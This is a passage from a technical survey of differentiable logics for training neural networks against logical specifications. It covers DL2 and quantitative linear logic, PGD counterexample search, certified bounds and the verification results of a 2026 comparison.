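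The search stopped at z = 0.9, although z = 1 is a worse violation, with an output of 4. L(¬φ) is zero at every counterexample, so minimizing it does not favor severe violations over slight ones. The loss that DL2 uses to update the weights can therefore be smaller than the worst-case loss even when the search finds a counterexample.

More seriously, the search can miss a counterexample that exists. PGD uses only the slope at its current point. On the spike network, the slope is zero everywhere outside the base of the spike, so a search that starts there never moves. The base is 0.00015 long, so even with perfectly chosen steps, the probability that 1,000 random starts all fail is 0.86, hardly better than the 0.90 for plain sampling.

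PGD does much better when the loss rises toward a violation from a wide region around it. Suppose the violating inputs again make up 0.01% of the range, but the search reaches them from 1% of all starting points. The probability that 1,000 starts all fail is then about 0.00004. PGD helps because a start can lead to a violation without landing on one. But we usually don't know what fraction of starting points lead to a violation, so we cannot turn a number of failed searches into a probability that the property holds. Repeated starts also take a lot of computation during training, and Kaulen and colleagues allow only one per search.

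If PGD finds an input with positive L(φ), the property is false, and evaluating the network at that input confirms this. If it finds none, the property might hold, or PGD might have missed a counterexample. Ślusarz and colleagues describe the perturbation that DL2 finds as the global minimum within the allowed region, but PGD isn't guaranteed to find it. Flinkow and colleagues measure success against PGD attacks separately from formal verification.

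Some methods, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, collect the counterexamples and keep training on them. This prevents later training from undoing earlier corrections, but it guarantees the property for all inputs only if the last search for counterexamples is exhaustive. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, this approach also tends to need specially designed initial weights and can produce networks that are hard to verify.

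### Can a shrinking average define "for all"?

The natural value for "for all x, φ" is the lowest value of φ in the region. Ślusarz and colleagues instead use what they call a minimised expected value. They take the point x_min where the value g(x) of φ is lowest, integrate g(x) times the probability density over a ball of radius γ around x_min, and let γ shrink to zero. They don't divide the integral by the probability of the ball.

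Without this division, the limit is zero whenever g is bounded near x_min, as it ordinarily is, because the density is at most 1 by their definition and the volume of the ball shrinks to zero. One example is the false formula "for all x between 0 and 1, x ≤ 0.5", with x distributed uniformly. Its lowest value is −0.5, at x = 1, on their reversed DL2 scale, where 0 means true and negative numbers mean false.

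| Radius γ | Integral over the ball | Integral divided by the ball's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.045 | −0.45 |
| 0.01 | −0.00495 | −0.495 |
| limit | 0 | −0.5 |

Taken literally, the definition therefore makes every such formula true in DL2. The definition of "there exists" has the same defect because it uses the same integral around the point with the highest value.

In fuzzy logics, 0 means entirely false, so the true formula "for all x, x ≤ x" has the value 0. Its negation is false but has the value 1. Gödel and product logic are therefore unsound under the literal definition.

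The paper's proofs don't use the integral. They argue that if the minimised expected value is the best possible value, φ must have that value at every input. This is correct for the plain minimum, so the proofs support soundness for that definition. Ślusarz and colleagues considered the plain minimum but rejected it because it would not generalise over DL2's implementation, which also takes an expected value. However, DL2 takes its expected value over data points and its worst case over perturbations, which are separate variables, so a definition of "for all" doesn't have to merge the two operations.

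Dividing by the ball's probability would fix the definition if g is continuous at x_min and every ball around x_min has positive probability. It would still fail for "for all x between 0 and 1, x ≠ 0.5". The DL2 value of x ≠ 0.5 is −ξ at x = 0.5 and 0 everywhere else, so the average over any ball is 0 and the false formula counts as true. The plain minimum is −ξ, so the formula correctly counts as false.

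For "there exists", the greatest lower bound of the loss over all inputs can be zero even if no input has zero loss. "Eventually" in signal temporal logic has the same problem. Some input always reaches the bound if the loss is continuous and the input x ranges over a closed, bounded region.

For a "there exists" formula, by contrast, one input with zero loss proves the formula, but positive loss on any number of sampled inputs doesn't disprove it. A requirement such as "for every x there is a y" has both problems, because the samples may not cover every x, and failing to find a y for a given x doesn't show that none exists.

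Ślusarz and colleagues used random sampling in their experiments and left methods for finding the minimum to future work. Zero logical loss in those experiments would cover only the sampled inputs.

### Bounding the worst case from above

PGD gives a loss that is at most the worst-case loss. Certified training approaches from the other side, by computing a number that is provably at least as large:

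loss at the input PGD finds ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

If the certified loss is zero, so is the worst-case loss, and the property holds at every input in the region.

The simplest way to compute such a bound is interval bound propagation. It starts with an interval for each input and computes an interval for each value that the network calculates from them. If the input intervals of a linear layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, its output intervals have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r. Here W contains the layer's weights, |W| contains their absolute values, and b contains the constants that the layer adds. (The appendix by Kaulen and colleagues omits b from the midpoint. This must be a slip, because the intervals could then miss the true outputs.) ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

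Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1. The output rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there, so its true maximum is 0.5. Interval propagation proceeds as follows:

- x lies between 0 and 1, and x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
- Their difference lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

The upper bound of 1 combines the value of ReLU(x) at x = 1 with the value of ReLU(x − 0.5) at x ≤ 0.5, and no single x produces both values.

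| Requirement | Does it hold? | Worst-case loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| f ≤ 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| f ≤ 0.8 | yes | 0 | 0.2 |
| f ≤ 0.4 | no | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The certified loss is sound but incomplete. A loss of zero proves that f ≤ 1 for every x between 0 and 1, including untested values. A positive loss can mean either that the requirement fails, as it does for 0.4, or that it holds but the bound is too loose to prove it, as for 0.8.

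Training on a loose bound can change a network that already complies. Suppose the first term has a weight w, so that f(x) = w × ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), and the requirement is f ≤ 0.8. At w = 1 the requirement holds, but the interval bound is w, so the certified loss is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Gradient descent lowers w to 0.8 to remove this loss, which reduces the output at x = 1 from 0.5 to 0.3. If 0.5 was the right prediction, training has made the network less accurate to meet a requirement it already met.

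### Tighter bounds and logical connectives

Splitting the input region makes the bound tighter. The upper bound for f is 0.5 on the interval from 0 to 0.5, and 0.75 on the intervals from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1. These three pieces cover the whole region and every bound is below 0.8, which proves f ≤ 0.8. For a piece of width h above 0.5, the interval bound is 0.5 + h, so proving a requirement closer to the true maximum takes more pieces. Although f ≤ 0.5 is true, splitting with interval bounds alone never proves it.

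Linear bounds can avoid this by keeping track of how each number depends on x. When z may be positive or negative, α × z is a lower bound for ReLU(z) for any α between 0 and 1. Since ReLU(x) equals x in our region,

f(x) ≤ x − α × (x − 0.5)

With α = 0, the largest value of the right side is 1, the same as the interval bound. With α = 1, the right side is 0.5 for every x, which is the exact maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN, covered in the tutorial on neural controllers, can adjust α to tighten its bounds.

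The same idea extends to whole DL2 formulas. DL2 adds losses for "and" and multiplies them for "or", and sums and products of non-negative numbers never decrease when one of the numbers increases. Replacing the loss of each comparison with an upper bound therefore gives an upper bound on the loss of the whole formula.

The bound for "or" can be loose even if the bound for each comparison is exact. Suppose a network has outputs u = 2 + 2x and v = 4 − 2x, where x is between 0 and 1. The formula (u ≤ 3) or (v ≤ 3) always holds, because u is at most 3 when x ≤ 0.5 and v is at most 3 when x ≥ 0.5. But each output reaches 4 somewhere in the region, 1 above the limit, so the certified loss is 1 × 1 = 1. Splitting the region at x = 0.5 gives a certified loss of zero on both halves, because u ≤ 3 throughout the first half and v ≤ 3 throughout the second.

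The tutorial describes a training method that uses such splits. The method divides the whole input domain into boxes and computes a lower bound in each box for a quantity g that must be positive. The loss is the average over the boxes of max(−lower bound, 0). Although the average is over finitely many boxes, zero loss covers every input in the domain because the boxes leave no gaps. If training cannot raise the bound in some box, the method splits that box further. On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting network was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

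This loss can be zero when the lower bound on g is exactly 0, which allows g to be 0. The specification requires g to be positive, so a small margin is necessary. The average must also include every box for the same set of weights. If a program computes the loss on small batches and changes the weights between them, the zeros come from different networks and don't certify the final one.

Several earlier systems trained on bounds of this kind. Mirman and colleagues introduced DiffAI in 2018, and in 2020 Lin and colleagues introduced ART, which also splits the input region. Yang and Chaudhuri's differentiable symbolic execution (2022) extends the approach to programs that contain neural networks.

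### Losses that mix bounds with attacks

Loose bounds often reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so recent methods combine certified training with PGD. Kaulen and colleagues compare two leading methods, MTL-IBP and SABR. The two losses look similar, but a value of zero would guarantee different things for each.

MTL-IBP uses the weighted average

α × certified loss + (1 − α) × loss at the input PGD finds

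where α is now a weight between 0 and 1. If both losses are non-negative and α is above 0, the average is zero only if the certified loss is zero, so it is sound. A small positive value is less informative. For the requirement f ≤ 0.4, the certified loss is 0.6. If PGD missed the violation, the average with α = 0.1 would be 0.06, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.1.

SABR runs PGD first and then propagates intervals only through a small box around the point it finds. The resulting bound is tighter but doesn't cover the rest of the region, and Kaulen and colleagues call the loss unsound. On the spike network, a PGD search that starts at x = 0.2 stays there. The output is 2 throughout a box from 0.1 to 0.3, so the loss for f(x) ≤ 3 is zero even though the spike near 0.5 violates the requirement.

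For classifiers, these methods usually apply cross-entropy to the bounds. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, but a value below ln 2 (about 0.69) is enough for the guarantee. Let dᵢ be a lower bound on the correct label's score minus the score of incorrect label i, across the whole region. The certified cross-entropy is ln(1 + Σ e^(−dᵢ)). If it is below ln 2, the sum is below 1, so every dᵢ is positive and the correct label scores highest throughout the region. Each image's loss must be below ln 2, because an average below ln 2 can include images with a much higher loss.

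Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods over the whole trade-off between ordinary and provably robust accuracy. For small pixel changes, SABR generally gave the best ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP the strongest guarantees. For larger changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, older methods that use only bounds and ordinary training were nearly as good. For these larger changes, the networks in their comparison with earlier work were provably robust on only about 34 to 35% of test images, so current networks are still far from a certified loss of zero across the dataset.

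If the requirement covers images that the network has never seen, certification also needs fresh samples, because a certificate for a training image covers only the cube around that image. Suppose a verifier proves robustness around each of 1,000 fresh images, drawn after training and tuning. The statistical bound then applies, with each image and its whole cube counting as one sample. With 95% confidence, the network fails somewhere in the cube for fewer than 0.3% of images. If we only know that PGD found no violation around those 1,000 images, the same calculation limits how often that PGD attack succeeds, not how often a violation exists.

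## What does a small loss that is not zero say about satisfaction?

A small DL2 loss guarantees that the specification nearly holds, but how large a violation it allows depends on how the formula uses "or". If a formula joins comparisons only by "and", a loss of ε means that no comparison fails by more than ε. For an "or" with k parts, it means only that the least violated part fails by at most the k-th root of ε. Training on a slightly stricter formula can turn these bounds into a proof that the original holds. Quantitative linear logic treats satisfaction as a matter of degree, so every value of the loss has a meaning. But at its training settings, neither of its yes-or-no readings reliably separates true formulas from false ones.

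### Does training reach zero?

The DL2 theorem states that the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. Capucci and colleagues object that the theorem is of little use because the loss is never exactly 0 in practice. They also object that it doesn't explain why lowering a positive loss should improve satisfaction, as it does in experiments.

The first objection is too strong, because a hinge is zero on a whole region and a network doesn't have to hit a single value. When DL2 searches for an input that satisfies a formula, it lowers the loss until the loss reaches zero or time runs out, and Fischer and colleagues report that it usually finds a solution. Individual samples often reach zero in training too. In 13 of their 16 supervised tests, the constraint held for more than 98% of the samples, so the DL2 loss for each of those samples was zero.

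Even an average loss over a dataset can reach zero. In *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) study a two-layer classifier with the loss max(1 − y × N(x), 0), where N(x) is the network's output and the label y is 1 or −1. This is the DL2 loss for the requirement y × N(x) ≥ 1. They prove that if a linear rule can separate the two classes with some margin, gradient descent brings the average loss to exactly zero after a bounded number of weight updates, and that this bound doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

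Their proof is for "leaky" ReLU units, which keep a small slope for negative inputs. With ordinary ReLU units, they show that training can get stuck at a positive loss. *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (2023) proves convergence to zero loss for ordinary ReLU units, but under assumptions that guarantee every training point always activates at least one neuron.

### Where the reply fails

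Equalities have no such region. The loss for u = 3 is |u − 3|, which is zero only at u = 3, and gradient descent tends to jump over that point. If u starts at 2.9 and each step moves it by 0.04, it goes to 2.94, 2.98 and 3.02, then back to 2.98, and the loss stays at 0.02. Smaller steps bring the loss closer to zero but usually don't make it exactly zero. One equality constraint from Fischer and colleagues requires a network that generates galaxy images to preserve the total brightness of its input.

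An average loss over data is also hard to bring to zero, because a single violating sample keeps it positive. Only 1 of the 16 supervised tests reached 100% constraint accuracy, so the average loss over the test samples was positive in the other 15.

The prediction loss can also hold the logical loss above zero. Suppose the data favour u = 4, the specification requires u ≤ 3, and training minimises (u − 4)² plus λ times a penalty. The best value of u depends on λ and on the shape of the penalty:

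| λ | Best u with penalty max(u − 3, 0) | Best u with penalty max(u − 3, 0)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 99 | 3 | 3.01 |

The plain hinge has slope 1 right up to the limit, so a large enough λ outweighs the pull of the data. The squared hinge loses its slope near the limit, so the data always win there. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) shows that this is general: when the constraint conflicts with the rest of the objective, a smooth penalty usually cannot enforce it with any finite weight. (Optimisation theory calls a penalty "exact" if a finite weight is enough, which is not the same as a loss being exact for a formula.)

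DL2 can produce either a hinge or a squared hinge for the same requirement. Writing u ≤ 3 as "(u < 3) or (u = 3)" squares the hinge, and the loss in this example then never reaches zero.

Finally, a network that reaches zero may not stay there. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, point out that a hinge has zero gradient where the constraint holds, so later training steps can bring violations back. They trained a small network to fit noisy data with a function that never decreases, and penalised negative slopes at 200 points. On a finer grid of 10,000 points, the slope was still negative at 0.6% of points on average. The violations were tiny, about 0.0003 at worst in an average run, but only 2 of 100 runs had none.

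Some of these violations may lie between the 200 training points. But Wiedemann and colleagues also saw violations appear and disappear late in training, after the network had fitted the data. Their alternative adds a second network that can output only positive numbers. The second network is trained to match the first network's slope, while the first is trained to bring its slope closer to the second's output. This training continues after the violations are gone, and all 100 runs ended without any. The average error on the data rose slightly, from 0.092 to 0.096.

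### What a small DL2 loss guarantees

For a single comparison u ≤ 3, a positive loss is the amount by which u exceeds 3, so a loss of 0.01 means that u is 3.01.

The loss for "and" is the sum of the parts' losses. No part's loss can exceed the sum, so if the total is ε, every comparison fails by at most ε. With n parts, the average violation is at most ε/n.

The loss for an "or" of k parts is the product of their violations, and the guarantee is much weaker. A loss of ε guarantees only that the smallest violation is at most ε^(1/k), because if all k violations were larger, their product would exceed ε. For example, ten violations of 0.5 each give a loss of about 0.001. The table shows how large the smallest violation can be when the loss is 0.001.

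| Parts in the "or" | Largest possible value of the smallest violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.93 |

The other violations can be arbitrarily large. The running example, (u ≤ 3) or (v ≤ 3), has a loss of 0.01 at both (3.1, 3.1) and (3.0001, 103).

The product also depends on the unit of measurement. If the ten violations of 0.5 are in metres, the loss is about 0.001. In centimetres, each violation is 50 and the loss is about 10¹⁷. The tenth root of the loss is 0.5 metres or 50 centimetres, which are the same length, so it is a better number to report than the loss.

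These rules combine for nested formulas. Assume that the formula contains only comparisons with ≤ or =, joined by "and" and "or", and that its loss ε is at most 1. If an "and" has loss at most δ, so does each of its parts. If an "or" with k parts has loss at most δ, at least one part has loss at most δ^(1/k). Let K be the largest product of these values of k along any path from the whole formula to a comparison. The formula then becomes true if we loosen every comparison by ε^(1/K).

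This bound can be loose. If we set its small constant to 0.05, the "people" constraint requires a probability to be below 0.05 or above 0.95. For a loss of 0.01, the bound guarantees that one of the two comparisons fails by at most 0.1. But the two violations always add up to 0.9 when the probability is between the limits, so the smaller one is only about 0.011.

The bounds partly resolve the second objection, because a lower loss guarantees that the formula holds within a smaller tolerance. But the actual violation can grow while the loss falls. If the two violations in the running example change from 0.1 and 5 to 0.6 and 0.6, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.36, even though the point is now further from satisfying the formula.

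### Proving the formula from a small loss

The bounds also show how a small positive loss can prove that a formula holds. We compute the loss for a stricter formula, in which every limit is tighter by a margin m of at most 1. If this loss is below m^K, the stricter formula becomes true when we loosen its comparisons by less than m, so the original formula is true.

For the running example with m = 0.1, the stricter formula is (u ≤ 2.9) or (v ≤ 2.9), and K is 2. Any loss below 0.01 proves that u or v is below 3. At (2.95, 2.95), the loss is 0.0025. Training therefore doesn't have to reach a loss of exactly zero, which considerably weakens the first objection. The test is sound but not complete, since the original formula also holds at (2.95, 8), where the stricter loss is 0.255, well above the threshold. The test also becomes impractical for long "or"s, because with ten parts and the same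 margin, the loss has to be below 10⁻¹⁰. As with the robustness margin, equalities first need a tolerance.

Without a margin, we can infer little from the average loss about how many inputs violate the formula, because the average also depends on how large the violations are. With a margin, every input that violates the original formula has a loss of at least m^K, so the share of such inputs is at most the average loss divided by m^K. If the average stricter loss in the running example is 0.0001, at most 1% of the inputs violate the original formula. This bound applies only to the inputs included in the average.

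### Should satisfaction be a matter of degree?

Capucci and colleagues' objections lead them to the more radical conclusion that satisfaction itself should come in degrees. A loss takes a range of values, and a yes-or-no notion of satisfaction cannot give a meaning to each of them. They add that the properties are seldom clear-cut, because they are about errors, distances and ratios. For example, suppose adversarial robustness requires that the output change by at most 0.1. If the outputs of two networks change by 0.0999 and 0.1001, the first network passes and the second fails, although they behave almost identically. Capucci and colleagues find this unreasonable.

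This is convincing when the limit is somewhat arbitrary, as 0.1 is in this example, but less convincing when a small violation has serious consequences. Wiedemann and colleagues give two such cases. In control engineering, a barrier certificate is a function whose properties prove that a system never enters an unsafe state, and a learned certificate proves nothing if those properties hold only approximately. In finance, even slight arbitrage (a risk-free profit) in a model of option prices is a significant problem for the pricing and risk models that depend on that model.

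A measure of degree can also show whether a specification is satisfied. In signal temporal logic, the size of the robustness value measures the margin of satisfaction or violation, and the sign shows which of the two it is, unless the value is zero.

### Proofs with numerical validity

Capucci and colleagues designed quantitative linear logic (QLL) for degrees of satisfaction. Its losses range from minus to plus infinity, and a lower loss means a truer statement. A loss of a corresponds to degree e^(−a), so a loss of 0 is degree 1, a loss of 2 is degree 0.14, and a loss of −1 is degree 2.7.

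The atoms of QLL are the network's outputs themselves instead of statements about them. The loss of the atom for output i is simply the value of that output. (For a classifier, this runs backwards. A higher score means that a class is more likely, but it makes the atom less true, so "this image belongs to class i" has to be the atom's negation.) The other rules are as follows, where a and b are the losses of φ and ψ:

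| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| not φ | −a |
| φ implies ψ | b − a |
| φ and ψ | (1/p) × ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) |
| φ or ψ | −(1/p) × ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) |

The "and" and "or" are the log-sum-exp versions of the maximum and minimum. The constant p, called the hardness, sets how close they are to the originals. (One equation in the paper by Capucci and colleagues exchanges the symbols for these two connectives. Their program code and the companion paper by Flinkow and colleagues agree with the table.) The comparison u ≤ 3 becomes the implication "3 implies u", whose loss is u − 3. At (5, 5), each comparison in the running example has loss 2, and "or" gives these values:

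| Hardness p | Loss | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.77 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.86 | 0.16 |
| infinite | 2 | 0.14 |

QLL differs from other differentiable logics in its notion of proof. A proof starts from axioms and applies rules to reach the statement to be proved. In most logics, a proof is either valid or not. In QLL, every axiom has a number, every rule combines the numbers of the steps before it, and the final number is the proof's validity. The provability of a statement is the highest validity of any of its proofs. Capucci and colleagues name Pavelka's fuzzy logic as one of the few forerunners of this approach.

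In ordinary logic, a proof of A is enough to prove "A or B". In QLL, a proof of "A or B" combines a proof of A with a proof of B, and at hardness p = 1 their validities add. If one part has no better proof, a special rule supplies a proof with validity 0. As a result, even the step from "A or A" to A has a provability of only 0.5 at p = 1, rising to 0.87 at p = 5 and 1 at infinite p.

To apply the logic to a network, Capucci and colleagues add an axiom for each output, whose validity is the output's degree. Their Theorem 6.4 then states that, for every input x and every hardness p,

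e^(−loss of φ) = provability of φ from these axioms

They define the left side as the degree to which the network satisfies φ at x. In the running example at (5, 5) with p = 1, each comparison has a proof with validity 0.135. The proof of the "or" has the sum of these as its validity, 0.27, which is e^(−1.31), as the theorem requires.

Some proof has this validity because the proof rules use the same arithmetic as the loss. It is harder to show that no other proof has a better validity, for example by going through an intermediate statement. The theorem also needs one rule beyond the basic system, because the axioms for data labels can have validity 0. Capucci and colleagues call the logical status of this rule their most pressing open puzzle.

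The theorem gives every value of the loss a logical meaning, but it compares the loss with provability from axioms that contain the network's own outputs, not with an independent standard of truth. Its answer to the second objection, about why lowering the loss helps, is therefore mostly true by definition, and a degree defined from the DL2 loss would answer the objection equally well.

In some applications, the degrees do have an independent meaning. If the atoms are the possible outcomes of a random event and their degrees are their probabilities, QLL at p = 1 computes conditional probabilities. For a fair die, "even" has degree 1/2, and the step from "even" to "six" has degree 1/3. A network's outputs generally have no such interpretation. A degree of 0.27 for the running example is not a probability, and it changes with p and with the unit of measurement.

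### Does a degree give a yes or a no?

Theorem 6.4 covers a formula at one input, without a "for all" over a continuous range of inputs, so the search for the worst input remains outside the logic. If PGD misses that input, the resulting degree is too high. Capucci and colleagues plan to add quantifiers that integrate over the inputs.

They also derive a yes-or-no result from the theorem, under which a network satisfies a formula if the formula's provability is above 0. But e^(−loss) is positive for every finite loss, so the running example passes this test at both (5, 5) and (1000, 1000). Its negation passes too, because changing the sign of a finite loss gives another finite loss.

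A loss can still be infinite, for example if the formula includes a data label of 0, whose loss is −log 0. But under the rules above, as long as the network's outputs are finite, only the formula and the labels determine whether the loss is infinite, so training cannot change this.

The test makes more sense in its original setting, where atoms have no numerical values. There, an unrelated atom B can be derived from A only by the rule with validity 0, so positive provability separates the provable statements of linear logic from the rest. It no longer does so once the network supplies an axiom with positive validity for every output.

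A stricter test is to require a provability of at least 1, which means a loss of at most 0. At infinite hardness, this works for formulas that join comparisons of the form u ≤ 3 by "and" and "or", because the connectives are then the true maximum and minimum. It does not work at finite hardness. With p = 0.25, the running example has a loss of −0.77 at (5, 5), so it passes the test although both comparisons fail by 2. With p = 5, the value that Flinkow and colleagues use in training, the same formula has a loss of −0.04 at (3.1, 3.1) and still passes.

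A network can even increase its degree of satisfaction by moving from a point where the formula is true to one where it is false. With p = 0.25, the formula is true at (3, 12), where its loss is −0.40 and its degree is 1.49, but false at (5, 5), where its degree is 2.17.

Implications can fail this test even at infinite hardness. The earlier example, "(5 ≤ 4) implies (5 ≤ 3)", is true, but in QLL its premise has loss 1 and its conclusion has loss 2, so the implication has loss 1 and fails. The soundness theorem of Flinkow and colleagues covers implication only because they define an implication as true when the conclusion's loss is no higher than the premise's.

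Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous bounds connecting the loss value to satisfaction of the original specification. For "and" and "or" at a single input, the safety thresholds for log-sum-exp provide such bounds. At p = 5, for example, an "or" of two parts is certainly true if its loss is below −0.14. Capucci and colleagues also suggest a simpler option, which is to train with a finite hardness p and then evaluate the trained network at infinite p. For formulas without negation or implication, a loss of at most 0 in that evaluation means that the formula holds at the input tested.

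## Do networks trained on these losses satisfy their specifications when checked?

Training on a logical loss usually makes a network satisfy its specification more often, but verifiers can prove this in far fewer cases than attack results suggest. In a 2026 comparison, the exact DL2 loss did worse than quantitative linear logic, which is not exact at the settings used. A network can also provably satisfy a specification without doing what the specification was meant to ensure. For example, it can satisfy an implication by making the premise false, or obey every rule about a set of concepts while misidentifying the concepts. An exact loss prevents neither problem, because the formula is true in both cases.

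### The 2026 comparison

Flinkow and colleagues trained networks with seven logics: DL2, signal temporal logic (STL) with the Varnai–Dimarogonas conjunction, quantitative linear logic (QLL), and the Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager fuzzy logics. Two of the four authors, Matteo Capucci and Ekaterina Komendantskaya, also wrote the paper that presents QLL, so QLL was tested partly by its own inventors. The team published its code and used the same training settings for every logic.

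The data were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes) and 340 photographs of dice, each with three visible faces. There were five specifications, each of which had to hold for every allowed change to an image:

- *Strong classification robustness*: the correct class's score stays above a fixed threshold.
- *Classification robustness*: the correct class keeps the highest score.
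- *Clothing/footwear*: the correct class scores at least as high as every class in the other group.
- *Not-both*: the network never reports two opposite faces of a die.
- *Exactly-one*: the network reports exactly one face from each opposite pair.

Verification is slow, so the networks were tiny, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels and two fully connected layers. Each trained for 100 passes through the data against AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. For each image in a fixed random subset of the test set, the verifier Marabou then had 30 seconds to prove the specification for the whole cube of allowed changes or find a counterexample. Verification took almost nine days, compared with less than four for training.

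The table gives the percentage of images for which Marabou proved the specification, averaged over five runs. The STL constant ν and the QLL hardness p are both 5 here.

| Specification | Data | No logic | DL2 | Best fuzzy logic | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong robustness | MNIST | 2.0 | 24.2 | – | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Strong robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 15.2 | – | 99.0 | 99.0 |
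| Classification robustness | MNIST | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Classification robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Clothing/footwear | Fashion-MNIST | 19.0 | 31.0 | – | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Not-both | Dice | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
| Exactly-one | Dice | 6.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 14.7 |

Training with QLL reduced accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, the networks trained for classification robustness classified 96.1% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 97.6% for networks trained without any logic. For clothing/footwear, the figures were 85.2% and 87.4%.

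Flinkow and colleagues overstate their results when they write that QLL gave substantially higher proof rates than every competing logic on every constraint. STL ties with QLL on strong robustness and is slightly ahead on not-both. If each logic uses its best parameter, QLL leads on not-both by only half a point, 82.9% to 82.4%. The results also vary widely between runs. The 46.0% proof rate for classification robustness has a standard deviation of 23 points. Marabou timed out on another 30% of those images.

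### Attacks that find nothing

The same study measured how often a PGD attack failed to find a violation. An attack needs a loss to climb, and Flinkow and colleagues ran each attack twice, once with the loss used in training and once with the QLL loss. For classification robustness on MNIST, the choice made an enormous difference:

| Training logic | No violation found, own loss (%) | No violation found, QLL loss (%) | Proved (%) |
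|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 |
| STL | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 |

The QLL attack found counterexamples for almost all the networks trained with fuzzy logics, even though these networks look best when judged by their own losses. Attacks using the fuzzy losses probably missed these counterexamples because those losses are flat at images that satisfy the specification, so they give the search no direction. Training uses the same kind of search, so these networks probably saw few real counterexamples.

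A network can do well against an attack and still violate its specification on many inputs. On strong robustness for MNIST, the attack with DL2's own loss found no violations in the DL2 networks. But Marabou proved the specification for 24.2% of images and timed out on 29.2%, so it found counterexamples for the remaining 47% or so.

### Did an exact zero help?

DL2 is exact, and so is STL for formulas without negation if a loss of 0 or less counts as true. QLL is not exact at a finite parameter, but it matched or beat DL2 on all seven rows. Soundness also made no visible difference among the fuzzy logics, since Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logic all had a proof rate of zero for classification robustness.

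On not-both, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks had the same accuracy and proof rates as the networks trained without logic, to the last printed digit, so the two logical losses probably had no effect on training. For Gödel logic, the negation the study lists would explain this, because it returns only 0 or 1 and therefore has no slope.

Strong robustness allows the cleanest comparison of the losses because it is a single inequality, with no "and" or "or". The STL and QLL losses for it are both the threshold minus the correct class's score. (The printed QLL formula has the inequality the wrong way round.) DL2 uses the same difference but replaces negative values with zero. The result is 24.2% with this cutoff and 93.4% without it. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the signed loss, which has no cutoff, suits cross-entropy better and keeps a slope for the attack to follow. The signed loss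 also rewards a network for exceeding the threshold, which leaves a margin for the inputs that PGD misses. Training with DL2 plus a safety margin would have tested that explanation, but they did not include it.

STL did no better than DL2 on clothing/footwear, so a signed loss is not enough by itself. Flinkow and colleagues point to the slopes of the STL conjunction, which differ considerably from those of the maximum, as a possible explanation, but they acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effect of a loss's range from that of its connectives.

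For classification robustness, QLL has a simpler advantage. The formula requires the correct class c to score at least as high as every class, including itself. Writing yᵢ for the score of class i, the QLL loss is therefore

(1/p) × ln(1 + Σ e^(p(yᵢ − y_c))), summed over the wrong classes i.

At p = 1, the QLL loss for this specification is exactly cross-entropy. At p = 5, it is one fifth of the cross-entropy computed on the scores multiplied by 5. Training with QLL on this specification therefore amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which minimises cross-entropy on attacked images. The networks trained without logic were never trained on attacked images, so the experiment doesn't show whether QLL improves on ordinary adversarial training.

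Like cross-entropy, this loss never reaches zero. The threshold is ln 2 for cross-entropy and ln(2)/5, or about 0.14, for this loss at p = 5. If this loss is below its threshold at an input, the correct class scores highest there.

### Earlier comparisons

Earlier studies relied mostly on attacks. In 2019, Fischer and colleagues reported satisfaction rates above 98% for DL2 in most of their supervised tests. They measured these rates on data points or on inputs found by PGD, and did not use a verifier.

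Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, compared DL2 with several fuzzy logics and ran a small verification experiment. The first three rows of this table give the percentage of test images for which an attack found no violation, and the last row gives the percentage for which Marabou found a proof.

| Specification | Data | Check | No logic | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
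|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output changes by at most 0.1 | MNIST | attack | 0.02 | 80.8 | 93.5 |
| Output changes by at most 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST | attack | 0.02 | 58.1 | 86.9 |
| Each group of signs has total probability near 0 or 1 | Traffic signs | attack | 63.6 | 88.6 | 94.2 |
| Correct class scores at least 3 | MNIST | proof | 0 | 14.6 | 5.4 |

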